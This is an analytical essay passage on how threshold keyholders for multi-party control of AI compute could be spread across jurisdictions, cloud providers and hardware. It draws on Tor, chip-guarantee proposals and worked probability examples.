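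Brief flooding also matters less when keyholders have more time. Tor's authorities must exchange their votes within five minutes, but keyholders who have a week to approve something can wait until the attack is over. They are less protected if approvals expire quickly and must be constantly renewed.

Deliberately choosing for diversity is much more practical with keyholders than with relays. The drawbacks of letting Tor clients choose relays by carrier or country mostly disappear for keyholders, who are chosen once, for everyone. The choice reveals nothing about individual users, and signing needs almost no capacity. An attacker might still offer a candidate from an underrepresented country, but the people choosing can investigate that candidate first.

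The advice on replacement also reverses. Tor clients keep their guards for months because every replacement is another chance to pick a hostile one. A threshold scheme stays secure after one key is stolen, so the danger is that thefts accumulate. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of stealing each of nine keys, and that thefts go unnoticed. If the keys never change, after ten years the attacker has a 40% chance of holding any given key and a 27% chance of holding at least five. If all nine keyholders create new keys every year, making old thefts worthless, the chance that the attacker ever holds five valid keys over the ten years is about 0.03%.

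Tor's expiring signing keys provide this kind of protection, and arma cited their expiry dates as a limit on how far an attacker could get by seizing one authority after another. But a new key does not help if the keyholder is being pressured to sign. Only replacing the keyholder would help, and each new keyholder, like each new guard, might be hostile.

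## How could keyholders for AI compute be spread across jurisdictions and providers?

No one has implemented multi-party control of AI compute. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2024 and sketched chips that could enforce them, but the proposals differ on who should hold the keys and what the keys should unlock.

### Who would hold the keys

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a shared start switch for large training runs, the months-long computations that produce new AI models. The chips would start only after every party had cryptographically signed the job. Within one country, the keyholders could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people open it. Sastry and colleagues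 call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios may justify it. A shared switch would make it harder for one party to act recklessly, but would also give enormous power to everyone with a veto.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists a similar switch among the features that a group of chip-producing states could require in the chips they make. Belfield compares it to distributing a veto.

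The most detailed designs are for the hardware lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which controls everything that goes in and out. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the processor's rules, and one rule could require several states to approve large new training runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor could reject any update that the chosen parties had not approved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the AI chip itself. Each block would check for a valid licence and stop essential operations if it found none, and issuing a licence could require several parties' consent. Petrie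 and colleagues are confident that some variant of their design is feasible, but several technical problems remain and early versions may have to compromise on security.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the keyholders to be a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Their public keys go into the processor when the device is assembled. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Every approver must sign each change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, for example, three months, and a chip without current rules locks. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

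Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry instead that a small group could use AI to seize power. Many of their keyholders would therefore work inside AI companies. Projects that use a lot of compute could need approval from more people, and contracts could let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. They also suggest sharing decisions between countries, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943.

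Several parties could also share the power to switch chips off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that slowing chips down remotely, revoking their licences or restricting where they work should require multilateral authorisation, and that no single government, vendor or regulator should control enforcement.

| Proposal | What needs approval | Who approves | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Starting a large training run | Regulators, auditors or an international body | All must sign |
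| Belfield | Starting a frontier training run | All parties to the arrangement | All must sign |
| Aarne and Petrie | Changing the rules on every chip | Major states or blocs | All must sign, but fewer can extend old rules |
| Davidson and colleagues | Compute-heavy AI projects | Several people, with company and government vetoes | More sign-offs for larger projects |
| *The Open-Weight Paradox* | Slowing, disabling or confining chips | Several governments or other bodies | Multilateral, with no fixed number |

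The power each keyholder has depends on whether the keys switch chips on or off. If all parties must sign before a chip starts, any one of them can keep it from starting. Aarne and Petrie also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. All those states must then agree to disable a user's chips, but a single state can keep a dangerous user's chips running.

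### Where the compute is and who controls it

It is easy to find keyholders with addresses in many countries, but much harder to find countries, cloud companies and chip suppliers that don't depend on one another.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels of control: the territory where the compute stands, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that sold the chips. They studied nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Only 24 countries had the equipment to train models.

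*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. The researchers collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 other countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. American companies also accounted for 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI purpose. In 26 countries, they accounted for all the value that the researchers could link to a US or Chinese operator. Chinese companies accounted for all of it in eight others.

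If value is a fair proxy for capacity, the United States can claim authority over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%

of the world's compute, either because it is on American soil or because an American company runs it. The calculation mixes two kinds of data, and Richardson and colleagues warn that theirs is an initial estimate that probably undercounts Chinese operators. On the other hand, they could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Of the value with a known operator, American companies had three quarters (48 ÷ 64). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also arrives at about 75% for the share of AI compute that the United States controls, with 15% for China and 5% for the EU.

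The chips come from even fewer sources. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts of a frontier AI chip, and that no other company can match its scale or yield. Sastry and colleagues point out that some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each controlled item of nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

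This concentration of chipmaking helps with enforcing rules on AI chips, because a few factories are easy to monitor, but it is a problem for choosing independent keyholders, since nearly everyone has the same suppliers.

### How a company's home state reaches abroad

International law recognises several grounds for a state's authority, including the territorial principle, which lets it regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle, which lets it give orders to its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States, China and others have used the nationality principle to make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. The American law is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that a provider controls.

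A government with a legal claim on a provider may still lack control, because the company may resist or the host country may forbid it to comply. An order for data also yields nothing usable if the provider stores a key that it cannot decrypt. Cutting off a customer is simpler, since the company only has to suspend an account.

In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for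 everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* traces the order to concerns that users could bypass safeguards on Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export controls had governed transfers of sensitive technology, and this order extended them to the mere use of a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government had not published the text. Anthropic still complied before lawyers debated the order. Even if a court later overturned such an order, the ruling would be little help to a keyholder who had needed to sign in the meantime.

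The case concerned access to models, not signing keys, so it is evidence that a state can block access but doesn't show whether a state could use someone else's key. It suggests that a similar order to a cloud company could cut off, on the same day, every foreign keyholder who depended on that company, wherever they lived.

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services in response to such fears. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI do increase domestic control, but often shift a customer's dependence rather than remove it. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which have different requirements for European ownership and localisation. A keyholder scheme also needs to test both ownership and location, because an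 American company's server in Frankfurt passes only the location test.

### Seven keyholders, one home state

This example is hypothetical, and its companies are invented. Seven keyholders live in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Switzerland, and any five of them can authorise a training run. The keyholders in Brazil, Canada, Germany and India keep their keys with Atlas, a large American cloud company. Those in Japan and Kenya use Beacon, a smaller American one. The Swiss keyholder uses a Swiss company.

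Suppose a company can use or withhold any key it stores, and its home state can order it to do either. A company or state that controls five of the seven keys can then authorise a run, and one that controls three can block a run because the remaining four are too few to authorise it.

| Who | Keys within reach | Can authorise alone? | Can block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | Yes | Yes |
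| Atlas | 4 | No | Yes |
| Beacon | 2 | No | No |
| Switzerland | 1 | No | No |
| Any other keyholder's country | 1 | No | No |

The United States is the only state that can authorise a run without anyone's consent, even though no keyholder lives there. Atlas is one key short of being able to do the same, but an outage there, a billing dispute or a hacker with an administrator's password could be enough to stop every run.

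A scheme can prevent this by limiting how many keyholders any common point of control may reach. To keep one party from authorising alone, the limit is k − 1. To keep it from blocking alone, the limit is n − k. To prevent both, the limit is the smaller of the two:

cap = min(k − 1, n − k).

When five of seven keys are required, this limit is min(4, 2) = 2. If each home state may reach at most two keys, seven keys need at least four home states, because three states could cover only six keys.

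| Signatures required of seven | Cap against misuse | Cap against blocking | Cap against both | Home states needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | No arrangement works |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | No arrangement works |

The bottom row describes the start switches of Sastry and Belfield, where everyone must sign. They protect best against misuse but not at all against blocking. The top row shows the arrangement where any one state's licence keeps a chip running. A scheme meant to resist both misuse and blocking needs a threshold near the middle.

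### Redrawing the group

The group can meet the cap without replacing anyone. Four keyholders move their keys to other companies:

| Keyholder lives in | Key stored before | Key stored after | States that can reach the key after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Atlas, United States | Atlas, United States | Brazil, United States |
| Canada | Atlas, United States | Atlas, United States | Canada, United States |
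| Germany | Atlas, United States | German company | Germany |
| India | Atlas, United States | Japanese company | India, Japan |
| Japan | Beacon, United States | Japanese company | Japan |
| Kenya | Beacon, United States | German company | Kenya, Germany |
| Switzerland | Swiss company | Swiss company | Switzerland |

The last column has to include the keyholder's own country, because a state can detain a resident as well as instruct a company. Counting only companies would make some unacceptable arrangements look acceptable. For example, if the Indian keyholder also moved to the German company, Germany would reach three keys and could block. Citizenship, employer and server location also count. A keyholder with a second passport may be within reach of a third state.

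In the new arrangement, no state can reach more than two keys, so none can authorise or block a run alone. The United States and Germany together can reach four keys, enough to block a run. With Japan, they could reach six, enough to authorise one. The two-key cap does not address which parties might act together.

### When allies count as one

The United States, Canada and Germany belong to the same intelligence-sharing group, the Fourteen Eyes. If they acted together, they could reach the Brazilian, Canadian, German and Kenyan keys and block any run. If Japan, an American treaty ally, joined them, they could reach every key except the Swiss one, as many as the United States could reach before anyone moved.

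A designer who counts these four countries as one can let them reach at most two keys in total, so at least five must be beyond their reach. Those five would have to be spread across at least three other independent home states, each able to reach no more than two keys. This is hard when American companies operate three quarters of the identifiable data centre value outside their own country, although storing a key requires far less than a data centre.

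If the world has only three independent blocs, a five-of-seven threshold no longer works, because at least one bloc must hold three or more keys and could therefore block a run alone. A four-of-seven threshold still works if the keys are divided three, two and two, but any two blocs can then authorise a run even if the third objects.

With two blocs, no threshold works. Let h be the number of keys that the larger bloc reaches. It cannot authorise alone if h ≤ k − 1, and it cannot block alone if h ≤ n − k. Adding these gives

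2h ≤ n − 1,

so the larger bloc would have to reach fewer than half of the keys. But one of two blocs always has at least half. More keyholders or a different threshold cannot change that.

A scheme for two rival blocs therefore has to sacrifice something, most obviously protection against blocking. If a run needs signatures from five of seven keys, and one bloc holds four keys and the other three, neither can start a run alone and either can prevent one. Many governments might want that. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because a state that others can outvote might face rules written against it, such as a limit on a type of chip that only it uses. They say a state needs n − k votes to block, but the correct number is n − k + 1.

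This is the strongest objection to the cap, which treats the ability to block as a weakness. A state that fears being outvoted considers that ability a safeguard. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept being outvoted if they did not know who would end up in the minority, or if their chips could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that allowed most ordinary uses. But they doubt that a major state would accept an indefinite ban on frontier research, and the technology for such a fallback is not ready.

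No distribution of keys can prevent the country where the chips are located from blocking their use by cutting the power or seizing the building. Keyholders elsewhere can stop that country from using the chips, if the locks hold, but cannot make it keep them running. For a cluster in the United States, the cap on blocking therefore protects against every state except the United States.

### Ties that nobody declared

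The cap works only if the people applying it know who can reach which key. In the redrawn group, one hidden tie is enough to break it. If the Swiss storage company secretly belonged to the German one, Germany would reach three keys and could block a run. Germany still could not authorise one, because even two linked states with two keys each would reach only four, which is too few.

A designer can allow for two home states secretly working together by keeping each state's keys below the cap. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, the cap is four keys, which is too few either to authorise or to block. If no home state can reach more than two keys, any two together can reach only four. This takes five home states instead of four, plus two more keyholders, and it fails if a third state joins them.

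Those who appoint keyholders can also look for ties between them, starting with contracts and passports. They should then ask who can reset each keyholder's password, where the backup is and who supplies the signing device. Two keyholders with different cloud companies may use the same recovery service, and whoever controls that service may be able to reach both keys.

### Ties that form later

A group of keyholders that passes every test when it is appointed can fail a year later if a cloud company buys a competitor or a keyholder takes a new job. Mergers among the large internet carriers changed Tor's dependence on them in the same way.

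*The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends sunset clauses, under which governance rules lapse unless someone renews them. Keyholders' appointments could lapse too, which would force a review of each keyholder's ties. But expiry creates another way to block compute, because if three of the seven appointments lapse during a dispute over renewals, only four valid keys remain and nothing can start. Staggering the dates so that no more than two appointments expire at once would keep at least five keys valid.

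A change of ownership needs to be dealt with before the next renewal date, so the scheme could require a keyholder to report it within days and to move the key or create a new one elsewhere. Having an alternative company ready in each home state would also help, because the pool of companies is small and someone looking for a replacement in a hurry may accept a poor one.

### Candidates chosen to fit the rule

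A rule that favours keyholders with rare backgrounds gives an attacker a reason to supply such candidates, just as an attacker might place Tor relays where a path-selection rule sends users. Suppose 50 people could serve as keyholders. Forty store their keys with American companies, and the other ten use companies from ten different countries. Three of those ten secretly work for an attacker, who needs three keys to block.

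If the appointing body picked seven of the 50 at random, all three would get in with a probability of

(7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.18%.

Under the cap, only two of the seven may depend on American companies, and the other five must come from the group of ten. The probability rises to

(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 8.3%,

or 47 times as much. The appointments would satisfy the cap on paper while one party held three keys.

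The comparison is unfair to the cap in one respect, because a random choice of seven from the 50 would almost always give the United States at least three keys, which is the weakness the attacker is trying to create. Vetting should therefore concentrate on the candidates whom the rule makes valuable to an attacker. The appointing body could also widen the pool, for example by helping candidates to store their keys themselves, which would make more of the 40 eligible and reduce the attacker's advantage.

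### One lock for every key

Everything so far assumes that the chips run only jobs that enough keyholders have signed. The guarantee processor checks the signatures, and anyone who can alter it can make it accept too few. No choice of keyholders can prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need their keys.

The processor's designer could deliberately leave a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie note that the US National Security Agency has been suspected of doing this with two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think open designs and detailed international review would make this harder, especially if rival states had to justify each design choice to one another. Software and chip logic are easier to check afterwards than physical protections, where the science is less mature.

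Their other remedy is to diversify the lock itself by having each of two rival blocs design and make its own guarantee processor. Every instruction would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too, and a third country could trust the device as long as the two blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

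Two processors in series form a two-of-two threshold. This makes misuse harder, but it also makes blocking easier because a fault in either processor stops the chip. The blocs would still need to trust the case around both processors, or put one bloc's case inside the other's.

The manufacturers pose a different risk. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the concentration of manufacturing that makes chips easy to track would also, in the worst case, make it possible to halt production of new ones. That would not by itself affect chips already in use, but anyone who can hold up updates can eventually stop a chip that needs them regularly.

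Some protections remove one weakness but create another that all the keyholders share. In Tor's voting procedure, a dishonest authority can sign two conflicting lists. Aarne and Petrie face the same problem with approvers who might secretly extend old rules for their own data centres. They suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that an approver could not sign two conflicting versions unnoticed. But all the keys would then be inside one type of hardware, and a single flaw might expose them all, whatever the keyholders' nationality.

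### Do more keyholders mean slower decisions?

Aarne and Petrie warn that more approvers take longer to agree, which matters when the technology changes quickly. A new restriction also has to wait for the approver who is least worried about the risk, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who isn't worried at all.

For routine approvals, the delay depends more on the share of keyholders who must sign than on how many there are. Suppose each of seven keyholders has an independent 90% chance of answering within a day. The chance that all seven answer in time is 48% (0.9^7). The chance that at least five do is 97%, the same as for at least two of three.

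A keyholder who answers a request may still refuse it. Keyholders need to know what they are approving, but Sastry and colleagues point out that details of a training run may be commercially or personally sensitive. Each additional keyholder is another person who could leak them. Cryptographic proofs might one day let a company show that a run meets certain conditions without revealing anything else, but that needs more research.

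How much delay a scheme can tolerate also depends on what it controls. A company planning a months-long training run can probably wait a week for approval, but a week is too long when keyholders must switch off a dangerous system. A scheme could therefore set different thresholds, for instance five of seven keyholders to start a run and three of seven to shut a system down. The lower threshold would make unjustified shutdowns easier, so it would suit a short pause better than a permanent ban.

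### The case for fewer keyholders

A small group is easier to protect and to check. Three keyholders with a threshold of two meet the cap if each is in a separate bloc. Each could keep its key in its own guarded facility without involving a cloud company, which would be expensive to do for nine keyholders. The states that matter most might also accept a small group more readily.

A small group of keyholders needs very good protection to match a larger group against misuse. If each of seven keyholders has an independent 5% chance of being captured, three keyholders would make misuse equally unlikely only if each had about a 0.14% chance, which is 35 times lower. For blocking to be equally unlikely, a 3.6% chance each would be low enough. The case for a small group is therefore much stronger where blocking is the main fear.

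Hidden ties between keyholders complicate the comparison between small and large groups. Three people form three pairs and seven form 21. If each pair has a 1% chance of a hidden tie, 3% of groups of three and 19% of groups of seven have at least one. But in a two-of-three scheme, a single tie gives one party enough keys both to authorise and to block. With seven keyholders from seven different home states, ties would have to connect three of them to allow blocking and five to allow misuse. The chance of ties connecting three is about 1%. Investigators could examine each pair more closely if there were only three. If that cut the chance of a hidden tie to about 0.35% per pair, blocking would be no more likely in the small group than in the large one, though misuse still would be.

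Better key protection can also help a group whose keyholders are poorly spread out. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for guarding digital assets, gives each keyholder a second secret to store apart from the signing key. An operation needs enough of both, so a thief who steals only the required number of signing keys can't authorize one. A thief with too few second secrets learns nothing about the others, even with unlimited computing power.

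In the original example, suppose the seven keyholders left their signing keys in place but each kept the second secret at home, out of reach of any American company. Nobody would have to change cloud companies or give up a seat. The United States could still reach six signing keys but none of the second secrets, so it could no longer authorise a run. It could still block every run by withholding the six keys, and Atlas could do the same with its four.
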